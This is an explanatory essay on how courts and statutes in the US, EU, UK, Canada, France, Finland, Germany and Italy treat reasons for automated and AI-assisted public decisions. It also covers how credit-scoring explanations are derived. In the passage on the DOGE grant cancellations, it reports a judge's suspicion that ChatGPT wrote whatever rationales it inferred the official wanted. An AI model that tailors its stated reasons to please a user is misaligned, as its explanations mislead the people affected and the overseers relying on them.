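The SEC reconsidered, refused the managers again on different grounds, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947 (Murphy, in *SEC v. Chenery Corp*). But the rule is stricter than the one judges apply to themselves, because an appeal court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons (*The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*).

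Lawyers and engineers use "post hoc" differently. To a lawyer, a post hoc rationalisation is a new ground that an agency offers after someone challenges its decision, and *Chenery* rules it out. Engineers use a post hoc explanation to recover the factors behind the original output, so an accurate one isn't a new ground. But a judge who first sees it in a government brief may well treat it as a new ground. An agency that uses a learned model would be wise to run its explanation method when it makes the decision and put the result in the file for the responsible official to read.

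The reasons must also be good. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that a road-safety agency had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts without properly considering a rule for airbags alone. An agency must look at the relevant data, consider the important aspects of the problem, and connect the facts to its choice.

Courts rarely ask whether an official's stated reason was the real one, but the Supreme Court did so in 2019. The Secretary of Commerce said he was adding a citizenship question to the census to help the Justice Department enforce the Voting Rights Act. According to Justia's case summary, *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), he had in fact started work on the question a week into his job with no concern for that law, and his staff had first asked other agencies to request the data. The Court sent the decision back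 because the evidence told "a story that does not match the explanation", as quoted in Steptoe's *Supreme Court Agrees with Judge Furman That Census Citizenship Question Was Added*. The Court distinguished this from the ordinary case of an agency that has both stated and unstated reasons.

That ruling is the closest American administrative law comes to requiring a faithful explanation, and lawyers dispute it. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before struck down agency action as pretextual, according to *The Supreme Court's Fractured Decision on the Citizenship Question* (2019), a commentary by the Independent Women's Forum, an advocacy group. Murray (2020) argues in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law* that the Act doesn't forbid pretextual explanations at all. If that is right, an agency could defend an AI agent's decision with any sound reason the agency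 gave at the time, regardless of what produced the decision. That would be risky under the 2019 ruling, because the AI agent's log may contain the kind of evidence that revealed the Secretary's pretext.

### Two systems that nobody could check

The Constitution adds a second duty, which also binds states and cities. Government can't take away someone's property without due process of law, and property includes welfare benefits and many public jobs. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The person deciding had to state the reasons and the evidence relied on, but didn't have to write a full legal opinion. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided what procedures are required by weighing the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), and both the risk of error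 and the value of further safeguards. An error-prone system therefore needs better explanations and appeals than a reliable one.

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a score bought from the software company SAS, which compared their students' progress on standardised tests with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its code as a trade secret, and the district didn't check the results. According to *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (S.D. Tex. 2017), even the teachers' expert, who had far more access than any teacher, couldn't reproduce the scores. If the district found a mistake, it wouldn't promptly correct the score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for every teacher and might change other teachers' results.

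The court compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over urine samples they couldn't retest. It let the due process claim go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. It rejected their other claims, including one that the score was an irrational measure of teaching, since the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The district settled that October, agreeing to stop using the method and pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

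The problem in Houston was that the formula was secret and teachers could not check their scores, not that the model learned from data. A secret formula written by hand would have had the same problem. The model did make checking harder, though, because each score depended on all the others. To verify her own score, a teacher would have needed data on every teacher.

Idaho's care budgets failed even though the calculation was simple. The state's Medicaid programme paid for about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community. Each year an assessor recorded a person's needs, and software converted the entries into a budget. One woman's calculation for 2011 started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then made further adjustments.

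When the state cut budgets, participants sued. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho quoted one notice, which told people that the department calculated their budget from information entered on a needs form but didn't explain why a budget was cut. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking reductions without proper notice, as Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015) reports. The appeals court found one version of the notice inadequate because it didn't specify why budgets had gone down. The notices came with a copy of the completed calculation, but it listed only the current year's additions and subtractions, not what had changed since the previous year.

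In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho also found the formula unreliable. Because of errors and gaps, the state could use only 733 of its 3,512 participant records to build the formula. It estimated that up to 15% of participants would get too small a budget but never checked how many did. Under a manual review process that the state later ended, staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The court held that such an unreliable formula arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. According to the participants' lawyers at the ACLU of Idaho, the state had at first refused to disclose the formula, calling the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets".

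The budget tool was a learned model, because its dollar amounts came from fitting past records, though anyone could add them up by hand. The court objected to bad data, a lack of testing and an appeal process that couldn't correct the mistakes, but not to the use of a learned model. It ordered the state to improve the tool and test it regularly. The ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still has no fair new system, despite a 2016 settlement and the appointment of a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

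One part of the ruling resembles a demand for written rules, though it concerns how people decide appeals. On appeal, a manager could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase, so she used her own judgement, and she didn't have to explain a refusal. The court ordered the state to define the standard in writing and give its reasons. A written standard can still leave the people deciding appeals room for judgement.

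### A secret score that passed

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's six-year prison sentence. Before sentencing him, the judge had read a report that included his results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The tool's maker wouldn't disclose how it weighed the factors. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas summarised the Wisconsin court's holding as allowing the tool as a "non-determinative factor". The Wisconsin court also required future reports to warn judges about the tool's secrecy and its other limits.

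Secrecy was again the main complaint. Loomis could check his own answers to the questionnaire but not how the tool turned them into a score. He lost because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. Requiring other grounds is a weak safeguard, since a judge who has read "high risk" may not know how much it affected the decision. Houston had also argued that its score was only one factor, but the court found that the district's own policies made it close to decisive. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice also considered how strongly lenders relied on a credit score.

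### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The most detailed ruling so far on generative AI in agency decisions dates from 7 May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). In that ruling, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) describes how two young officials from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, chose which of the Endowment's grants to cancel. The US government cancelled more than 1,400 of them in April 2025.

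One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each project and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither official read the applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. It also answered yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a project with veterans in West Texas.

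The grantees received none of these explanations. One version of the cancellation letter said that their grants no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had materially failed to comply with the grant terms, although DOGE hadn't examined anyone's compliance. When they sued, the government produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none mentioned ChatGPT. In December 2025 Judge McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete. She cited *State Farm* and the rule against after-the-fact reasons, and held that a court can't review a decision without the materials the decision-makers considered. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. An agency that uses an AI agent should expect to hand over the prompts and outputs too, and should keep them from the start.

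The final judgment rested on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority. Bloomberg Law's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that McMahon permanently blocked the cancellations. She didn't decide whether reasons written by a language model can ever satisfy the Administrative Procedure Act. But she rejected the argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, calling ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument," as quoted in SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*. An agency that acts on a model's reasons therefore can't disown them later. McMahon also suspected that ChatGPT had produced whatever rationales it inferred Fox wanted. If so, they wouldn't have accurately explained even the model's own classification.

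Fox had also used a fixed rule, searching the grant descriptions for a list of words that included "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". A keyword search is deterministic and anyone can read it, but McMahon held that this one sorted grants by protected characteristics. The list made the unlawful criterion easier to prove, but it made the decisions no more lawful than ChatGPT's answers did.

More cases are likely. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn government actions made with AI. An agency can't support a decision with a study that doesn't exist, whether a person or a model invented it. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes a ruling against the US health department over the research it cited in calls for grant applications.

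### Europe, the United Kingdom and Canada

Courts elsewhere also want reasons that the authority had when it decided, but they differ on when it owes them.

| Source of the duty | When an authority owes reasons | What the reasons must do | Reasons offered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | EU institutions and agencies owe them for their decisions | Let the person understand the decision and a court review it | Generally too late if they first appear in court |
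| UK common law | There is no general duty, but fairness often requires reasons, as do many statutes | Be intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute | Courts may accept an elaboration but are wary of a new reason |
| Canada's *Vavilov* decision (2019) | When a statute or procedural fairness requires them | Justify the result on the facts and the law, with more care where the stakes are high | A court can't replace a flawed basis with a better one |

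Article 41 itself covers only EU bodies, but national authorities owe similar duties under general principles of EU law when they apply that law.

In *Vavilov*, an official had cancelled the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. The Supreme Court of Canada found the decision unreasonable because the official hadn't dealt with important legal arguments against it. Under this approach, reasons have to respond to what the person said. If a woman sends three pages about her illness and is told only "criterion 4 not met", the reply may accurately report the result of a fixed rule, but the decision could still be unreasonable because the reply doesn't address her letter.

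Canada also has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making for federal departments. It covers both rule-based systems and machine learning, and sorts them into four levels by their likely impact. At the higher levels, the department must explain a refusal and the principal factors behind it without being asked, and a person must make the final decision. None of these general duties requires fixed rules, although some narrower laws do.

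### Whether a correlation can be a reason

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in 2017 and 2019 that American agencies can use machine learning and still meet their duty to give reasons. In their view, the law requires an agency to justify its decision, but not to reveal every detail of how it reached it. Courts already defer to agencies on technical methods. An agency could therefore meet its duty by explaining what its algorithm predicts, what data it uses and how well it performed in tests, and by showing that it worked properly in the case at hand. Frankfurter's remark about artistic refinement supports their view.

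Critics reply that a statistical correlation isn't a reason under a statute. A correlation can show that people who resemble the applicant usually don't qualify, but the statute requires the authority to decide whether this applicant does.

Suppose a law says an official "may pay a heating grant to anyone who would otherwise suffer serious hardship". The office trains a model on 20,000 past decisions. A widower with a lung condition applies, and the model gives a 22% chance that an official would have paid him, so the office refuses. Following Coglianese and Lehr, it tells him that the model predicts officials' decisions, agreed with them in 93% of test cases, and used the correct data about him. That is a fair defence of the model, but he still doesn't know why the office thinks he can afford to heat his home.

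Suppose the factors that most lowered his score were that he applied in March and that he rents from a housing association. Both may correlate with past refusals, but neither shows that he can do without the grant. If the main factor had been his savings of £9,000, the office would have had a reason, even though the model had learned the connection from data. A factor can serve as a reason if it is relevant to the statutory question, regardless of how the system came to use it.

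Coglianese and Lehr's argument is stronger when the statute requires a prediction. If a law requires inspectors to visit the restaurants most likely to break hygiene rules, a tested correlation is the right kind of evidence.

A fixed rule could do worse than the model on the heating grant. The office might refuse everyone with more than £500 in savings, which would give the widower a clear and faithful reason. But in English law, an authority with discretion can't apply a policy so rigidly that it won't listen to someone with something new to say. His £600 might be set aside for his wife's funeral. If the rule allowed no exceptions, the refusal would probably be unlawful because the office hadn't used the discretion the statute gave it.

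A language-model agent could at least write the right kind of reason. It could read the file and explain that the widower's savings would cover his heating until spring. The office would then have to ask whether that reason had led to the refusal.

### The double-standard objection

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan argued in 2019 that critics often ask more of algorithms than of people. Officials also write their reasons after deciding, and those reasons may not be what caused the decision. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them named its position as a reason. Zerilli and his co-authors concluded that explanations of algorithmic decisions should give the kind of practical reasons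 we accept from people, rather than describe the algorithms' inner workings.

The stockings experiment suggests that officials often don't know why they decided as they did, and the law generally doesn't require them to know. American courts normally avoid investigating an official's mental processes, though the census case was an exception. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who wants an agent to account for every step of its computation, since no court requires a comparable account from a civil servant.

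The objection that machines shouldn't be held to a higher standard than people is weaker against a demand for extra testing. A biased official affects her own caseload, while Idaho's formula set budgets for thousands of people. A model is also much easier to test, because it can decide the same file again with one fact changed, while an official can't look afresh at a file she has already seen. It is therefore fair to require evidence about a machine's decisions that a person couldn't supply about their own.

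An official can also answer for a reason in a way that a model can't. One of the humanities grants was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an 1873 attack on Black people in Louisiana. The grantees' lawyers asked Fox under oath whether he agreed with ChatGPT that the film counted as DEI. He said yes, because it was "focused on a singular race", and McMahon used his answer as evidence that the government had classified grants by race. Asking ChatGPT the same question a year later would have produced new text, with no assurance that it described the original decision.

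## Laws that allow only rules fixed in advance

General duties to give reasons let a public authority choose its software, but a few European laws restrict what it may automate. Some of their provisions come close to requiring a deterministic decision layer. These laws bind public authorities and companies that carry out public tasks, such as Finland's pension insurers, but not a private bank deciding on a car loan.

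The laws restrict different kinds of automation. French law and the EU's passenger-data rules exclude models that change their own criteria while in use. Finland doesn't let any learned model make the final decision, even one that never changes. Germany's general rule restricts automating discretionary decisions, where the law lets an official choose the outcome, and doesn't mention learning.

### Frozen and self-changing models

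A learned model is frozen if its developers stop training it before anyone uses it. Its weights, the numbers that determine how much each fact counts, then stay the same until someone installs a new version. A self-changing model keeps learning from the cases it handles.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to pick out claims that may contain errors, and officials report back what they find. Until the office replaces it, a frozen model might add the same 0.4 points to the score of anyone who moved house in the past year. A self-changing model might add 0.4 on Monday but 0.6 on Friday, after officials find errors in several movers' claims. Two people with identical files could then get different treatment in the same week, although nobody at the office decided they should.

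Many arrangements fall between these two. An office might retrain its model every month and have staff test and approve each version before using it, or it might let the software install a new version overnight without anyone's approval.

An agent that keeps notes on earlier cases can also gradually change how it decides, even though its weights are frozen. A supplier might also replace the model behind an online service without consulting the authority that uses it.

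### Bans on models that revise their own rules

In 2018 French senators challenged a data-protection bill that let authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. They argued that officials would give up their judgement, and that self-learning algorithms could end up applying rules that nobody had published. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the provision but spelled out its limits in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*.

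Under the bill, an authority had to keep control of its algorithm and any changes to it, so that it could explain to a person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had applied the algorithm to them. The court concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. This ban probably covers an agent that rewrites its own notes between cases. It doesn't cover a frozen model, and an office can still retrain its model every month if its staff really check and approve each version.

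The ruling lists other conditions that apply to frozen models too. The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, if she asks, describe its main features. It can't let the algorithm decide alone if the law bars it from disclosing how the algorithm works, or if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. If she appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the decision without relying only on the algorithm.

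The court also described the permitted algorithms as applying rules and criteria that the authority defined in advance. This doesn't necessarily exclude learned models, whose weights come from data. The court objected to revision without validation, which suggests that an authority can adopt a model's weights by testing and approving them. The requirement that the algorithm must apply only the law in force is a more serious obstacle, because a pattern in past cases isn't law.

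These limits do not apply if people make the decision. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) concerns a challenge by the student union UNEF to the secrecy of the algorithms universities use to sort applications. The court accepted some secrecy, partly because a committee still had to judge each application, but it required universities to publish their criteria afterwards.

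An EU directive requires airlines to send passenger data to special units in each country, which may compare the data with "pre-determined criteria" to find suspects the police don't yet know about. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that this phrase rules out self-learning systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process", including the criteria and their weighting, as quoted by Verfassungsblog (2023).

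On a close reading, that sentence bans only models that change themselves. Some academic commentators nevertheless think the judgment effectively bans machine learning for this purpose, and the Court's next paragraph supports them. There the Court warns that AI is so opaque that it may be impossible to find out why a program flagged a passenger. An official then couldn't review the match properly, and the passenger couldn't effectively challenge it in court. This concern also applies to a frozen neural network, which is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

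The narrow reading fits the Court's wording better, but a unit relying on it would still have to deal with opacity. A frozen scorecard that officials can read would probably be acceptable, but a frozen model that nobody can explain probably would not, because the directive requires a person to review every match. The Court noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers cleared at least five out of six people whom the automated checks had flagged. Verfassungsblog calls the ban's exact scope debatable but says the Court clearly insists on meaningful human intervention.

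Authorities can fix the criteria in advance without publishing them. The Court allowed them to withhold the criteria from a passenger during the administrative procedure, as long as she can understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court.

### Finland's requirement for written rules

Finland has gone furthest. *Automated decision-making*, a page by the pension insurer Varma, reports that parliament approved general legislation on automated decisions in February 2023. The law took effect that May, with 18 months for existing systems to comply.

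Section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act applies when an authority decides a matter automatically, with no person reviewing and approving the final decision. The authority may do this only if the matter doesn't require case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the facts that require it. The decision must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up from the applicable law and "prior discretion", according to Job Market Finland, a public employment website.

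A learned model can't meet this requirement by itself, even if its weights are frozen. Its developers chose the training data and approved the result, but nobody derived the weights from the statute. Hirvonen (2023), a doctoral researcher in law, described the reform as limited to rule-based automation. Fully automated decisions by Finnish authorities therefore need fixed rules to be lawful.

Section 53e requires the authority to draw up the rules. An official who writes "we register a name unless an identical one exists" does something different from an official who approves 20,000 fitted weights, because she can say which law the rule comes from. The difference matters because PRH, the Finnish Patent and Registration Office, bases its automated decisions on legislation or "established decisional practice", and a model trained on 20,000 past decisions could be described as a summary of that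 practice.

The Finnish law still leaves room for discretion and for learned models. For example, an official could assess whether a claimant's illness prevents her from working, and software could then calculate the payment. A learned model could advise an official who makes the decision, because section 53e covers only decisions that nobody reviews. At the Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), a case that doesn't meet the conditions for automation goes to a person, according to the centre's *Automated decision-making*. The centre tells people when it has decided their case automatically, and they can apply for a review of a refusal.

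### Limits on automating discretion

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion if a law says she "may" waive a fee. She has a margin of assessment if the law uses a term such as "suitable" and the courts leave the final judgement to her. Lexmea, a study site for lawyers, reproduces section 35a in *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*.

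The section doesn't exclude learned models, even ones that change themselves, but in practice it leaves them little to decide. If the law requires the authority to issue a parking permit to every registered resident with a car, a simple rule gives the one right answer. A model that predicts that answer correctly 97% of the time would be worse, because it would wrongly refuse some residents. A model is more useful for establishing the facts, for example by reading an address from a scanned document.

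German tax and social law have their own, more permissive provisions. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code and section 31a of Book X of the Social Code already give legal permission for full automation where there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. Neither mentions discretion, but a case that calls for judgement will usually provide such a reason. Section 31a also requires a benefits authority to take account of relevant facts the person supplies, even if the automated process wouldn't have picked them up.

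Tax offices may also use risk-management systems to decide which returns an official should check. The Fiscal Code requires them to select some returns at random and to let officials choose others themselves. It forbids publishing details of the system if that could undermine fair and lawful taxation. A taxpayer may therefore never learn why the software picked her return, although an official then decides what she owes.

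German law on this point has changed little recently but may change soon. The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026) amended the Administrative Procedure Act in July, mostly on electronic communication, and did not change section 35a. A further bill to develop the Act was due to reach the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026, according to the Bundesregierung's *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026). The industry association Bitkom notes that the federal government, in its separate modernisation agenda, promises a legal basis for fully automated decisions.

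The Bundesregierung's *Modernisierungsagenda* also describes a plan called "Law as Code", under which the state would publish executable code alongside new laws, and agencies and companies could build that code into their software. Only the written law would be binding. If the plan works, authorities would no longer have to translate each statute into software themselves, which would make fixed rules cheaper to maintain.

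Austria's procedural law currently requires a person to approve official decisions, but a 2026 government bill would allow fully automated ones, according to documents published by the Austrian parliament.

In Italy, judges set the limits first. The education ministry had used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools, and some teachers complained that it had sent them far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got the posts they wanted. In April 2019 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, treated the algorithm as an administrative rule that people make and a machine applies. The rule had to provide an answer for every possible case. Officials could exercise discretion when designing the software, but they couldn't leave any to the software.

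The same ruling told authorities to keep testing and updating their algorithms, especially those that use deep learning, so it doesn't seem to require handwritten rules. In December 2019 the court went further and found no reason to limit algorithms to decisions that involve no discretion. It required that people be able to learn that an authority used an algorithm and understand its logic, that a person be able to check and overrule the result, and that the algorithm not discriminate. The court did not accept a supplier's wish for secrecy as an excuse. It repeated these conditions in February 2020.

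Italy's Law 132/2025 has since narrowed what those rulings allowed. Under article 14, public authorities may use AI only to support their decisions, and a person remains solely responsible for them. The law uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI, which excludes simple rules written by people. It therefore seems to let an authority automate a decision with fixed rules, subject to the court's conditions, but not with a machine-learning model. Italian law is now similar to Finnish law on this point.

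### A frozen model that screens benefit claims

Suppose a city pays housing benefit to tenants whose income is below a legal ceiling. The benefits office has trained a model on past claims to estimate how likely claimants are to have understated their income. The office tested the model, froze it in January and will replace it next year. A woman whose income is below the ceiling applies, and the model gives her a score of 0.83, mainly because she has had three jobs in a year.

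The office could send every claim scoring above 0.7 to an official, who reads the payslips and decides, and settle the rest with a fixed income test. Or it could automatically refuse every claim scoring above 0.7. The table applies only the laws described above. The office would also have to comply with data-protection and discrimination law.

| Country | The model picks claims for an official to check | The model refuses claims by itself |
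|---|---|---|
| France | Lawful, because the model doesn't decide the claim | Unlawful, because having three jobs isn't a legal ground for refusal |
| Finland | Probably lawful, because an official or a written rule decides each claim | Unlawful, because the office didn't derive the model's criteria from the law |
| Germany | Probably lawful, since section 31a leaves doubtful cases to officials | Unlawful, because a doubtful claim is a reason for an official to handle it |
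| Italy | Lawful if the office can explain the model's logic | Unlawful under the 2025 statute, because a person must decide |

Freezing the model doesn't make the automatic refusals lawful anywhere. Even in France, where freezing it removes the objection that the model revises itself, the refusal would be based on a likelihood of error rather than on the claimant's income.

The French answer could change if the model established a fact that the law makes decisive. Suppose the benefit is available only for a tenant's main home, and a frozen model infers from her electricity use that she lives elsewhere. The office would be applying a legal criterion. A French court might accept the refusal if the office could explain the inference in detail, used no sensitive data and let an official reconsider the case on appeal. The refusal would still be unlawful in Finland, because weighing that kind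 of evidence requires case-by-case consideration.

France's family-benefits agency has used a model of the first kind, which scores recipients to select some for checks. In 2024 fifteen organisations challenged it before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court, mainly on grounds of privacy and discrimination (application published by Amnesty International, 2024). A selection model can therefore satisfy the 2018 ruling and still face a serious legal challenge. Following the SCHUFA judgment, a court might also treat the score itself as the decision if officials nearly always refused the claims a model flagged.

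An office may not need a learned model to find these errors. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entlastung der Sozialverwaltung* (2026), a bill from Germany's upper house, would have benefits authorities regularly compare recipients' data with other agencies' records, including periods of insured employment. If the records show that a claimant had a job from March to May that she didn't declare, the office can ask her about it, and she can explain or correct the record. She couldn't do that if the office gave her only a model's score, such as 0.83.

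### How much rests on explanation

These laws protect different things. If a method could faithfully explain any model's decision in plain language, some of the restrictions would lose much of their justification, and others would be unaffected.

The French ban on self-revising algorithms depends most on explanation. The court derived it directly from the authority's duty to explain how it had treated a person, so a reliable way to explain each decision would weaken the case for the ban. The separate requirement to apply only the law in force would remain. In the passenger-data case, reliable explanations would answer the Court's concerns about opacity, human review and an effective remedy. But the directive would still require "pre-determined" criteria, so a system that changed its criteria by itself would still conflict with it. Reliable explanations would also make it easier to meet the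 Italian court's demand for understandable logic, but the 2025 statute would still require a person to take responsibility.

A Finnish authority couldn't justify letting a learned model decide alone by showing that the model's explanations were accurate, because Finland's restriction mainly concerns legality and accountability. The Finnish constitution requires public power to have a basis in law and makes officials answerable for their acts. Before the reform, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee had objected that nobody was clearly responsible for an automated decision. Written processing rules address this because identifiable people draw them up and approve them.

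Germany's section 35a has even less to do with explanation. Section 39 of the same Act lets an authority omit the reasons for a decision it made automatically if the circumstances don't call for them. A German authority may therefore have to use a system simple enough to leave no room for judgement, but not have to give the person its reasons.

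## Drawing reasons from a learned scoring model

Where the law lets a learned model decide, a lender can get the true reasons for each refusal in two ways. It can use an inherently interpretable model, whose workings people can read directly, or it can use a model that nobody can read and find the reasons with a post-hoc method. Either way, the lender usually has to choose what to compare the applicant with, and that choice can change the reasons.

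### Models that people can read

The most familiar readable model in lending is the points scorecard. Its developers divide each fact about past applicants, such as how much of their card limit they used, into bands. As Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) explain in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, each band then gets a "weight of evidence":

weight of evidence = ln (share of defaulters in the band ÷ share of non-defaulters in the band)

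Suppose 20% of defaulters had used more than four-fifths of their card limit, compared with 5% of people who repaid. The weight for that band is ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05), or about 1.39. The developers then fit a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to find a coefficient for each fact that reflects how much it should count alongside the others. They multiply each weight by its fact's coefficient and usually rescale the product into points.

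A band's points stay the same whatever the rest of the file contains. Someone who uses 85% of her limit gets the same points for it whether she has a clean fifteen-year record or a two-year record with recent arrears. Lenders who want the effect to depend on the rest of the file often use gradient-boosted trees, which add the outputs of many small decision trees and are much harder to interpret.

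An additive model is a more flexible relative of the scorecard. It replaces the bands with curves:

f(x) = b + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a starting value, and each g is a curve that the developers fit to data and can plot. If a higher score is better, the applicant's shortfall on factor k is gₖ(rₖ) − gₖ(xₖ), where x is her record and r is the reference record the lender compares it with.

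Developers can also force a model to move in only one direction for a given factor, so that an extra missed payment can never raise a score. This constraint, called monotonicity, prevents some absurd reasons, though it doesn't make a neural network readable. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) found several such reasons in a boosted-tree model without the constraint. For one refused applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that could win approval was a drop of at least 581. Another was using 99% of her available credit and would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, written at the US bank Wells Fargo, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) argue that every credit model should be monotone in the factors where lenders expect risk to move one way.

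### One scorecard, three first reasons

Suppose a scorecard starts everyone at 140 points and has a pass mark of 600. An applicant scores 490. The table gives her points on each factor, three sets of points the lender could compare them with, and how far short she falls.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those just passing | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 70 | 120 (50 short) | 100 (30 short) | 160 (90 short) |
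| Time in job | 40 | 60 (20 short) | 75 (35 short) | 80 (40 short) |
| Recent enquiries | 90 | 100 (10 short) | 95 (5 short) | 110 (20 short) |
| Missed payments | 150 | 190 (40 short) | 170 (20 short) | 300 (150 short) |
| Total, with the base | 490 | 610 | 580 | 790 |

The main reason for refusing the applicant is her card use if the lender compares her with people who barely passed, her time in job if it compares her with all applicants, and her missed payments if it compares her with the maximum score. The main reason varies even though the scorecard is deterministic, anyone can read it, and nobody disputes her score.

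The official commentary on US credit law accepts the first two comparisons. A lender that used the maximum would have to show that its results were substantially similar, which would be hard in this applicant's case. Comparing with the maximum also tends to rank the factor with the most points first. Missed payments are worth up to 300 points here, so most people who have missed any will lose the most points on that factor. Even so, Nair and colleagues describe comparison with maximum or near-maximum values as common practice.

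The differences shrink if the notice lists two reasons, because card use is among the top two in every comparison. If it lists four, only the order differs, because this scorecard has just four factors. With a 30-factor model, the listed reasons could differ much more.

The comparison with just-passing applicants also shows this applicant which factors to improve first. If she matched their average on card use, she would score 540. Matching it on missed payments too would bring her to 580, and matching it on time in job as well would bring her to 600, which passes. If she instead matched the average of all applicants on every factor, she would score 580 and the lender would still refuse her.

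*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for a reference close to the pass mark. A notice has to explain why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, and it should show her where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' illustration instead uses a reference with a predicted default risk of 1.6%, although their hypothetical lender approves anyone with a risk of up to 25%. A refused applicant could fall far short of that reference on a factor on which she barely differs from people who only just passed.

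A lender should choose one comparison in advance and apply it to everyone. Otherwise an employee could try all three comparisons and send the least embarrassing reason, and every letter would still match the scorecard. A fixed rule is valuable here for selecting reasons, but it has no part in the lending decision.

### Shapley values

For a model without a points table, engineers often use Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains from a cooperative game among its players. Nair and colleagues apply a version known as baseline Shapley to credit refusals:

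1. Choose a reference record that the model would approve.
2. Change its factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far each change lowers the score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order, because the effect of a change can depend on what has already changed.
4. Average the drops for each factor, and report the factors with the largest averages.

For a score on which higher is better, the formula is:

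φₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S) − f(S with k) ]

The model has n factors, and the sum covers every group S that leaves out factor k, including the empty group. Here |S| is the number of factors in S, and f(S) is the score of a record with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference's values for the rest. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S change before k.

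Shapley values always add up to the gap between the reference score and the applicant's score. On a scorecard the order makes no difference, so the Shapley values are the shortfalls in the table. Against just-passing applicants they are 50, 20, 10 and 40, which add up to the gap of 120 points.

A model with ten factors requires 1,024 scores for each applicant and reference, and the number doubles with every extra factor. For larger models, engineers generally use SHAP, a family of software tools that approximates Shapley values and usually averages over many records instead of a single reference.

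Overlapping factors can crowd out other reasons. In the simulated card data that Nair and colleagues used, one refused applicant had bad values on three closely related measures of arrears, which took three of the top four places when each was counted separately. As a group, they accounted for 76% of the gap, and length of credit history came second with 30%. These percentages add up to more than 100 because other factors counted in the applicant's favour. Sudjianto and Burakov group card balance, limit and utilisation because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone would create a record that no applicant could have.

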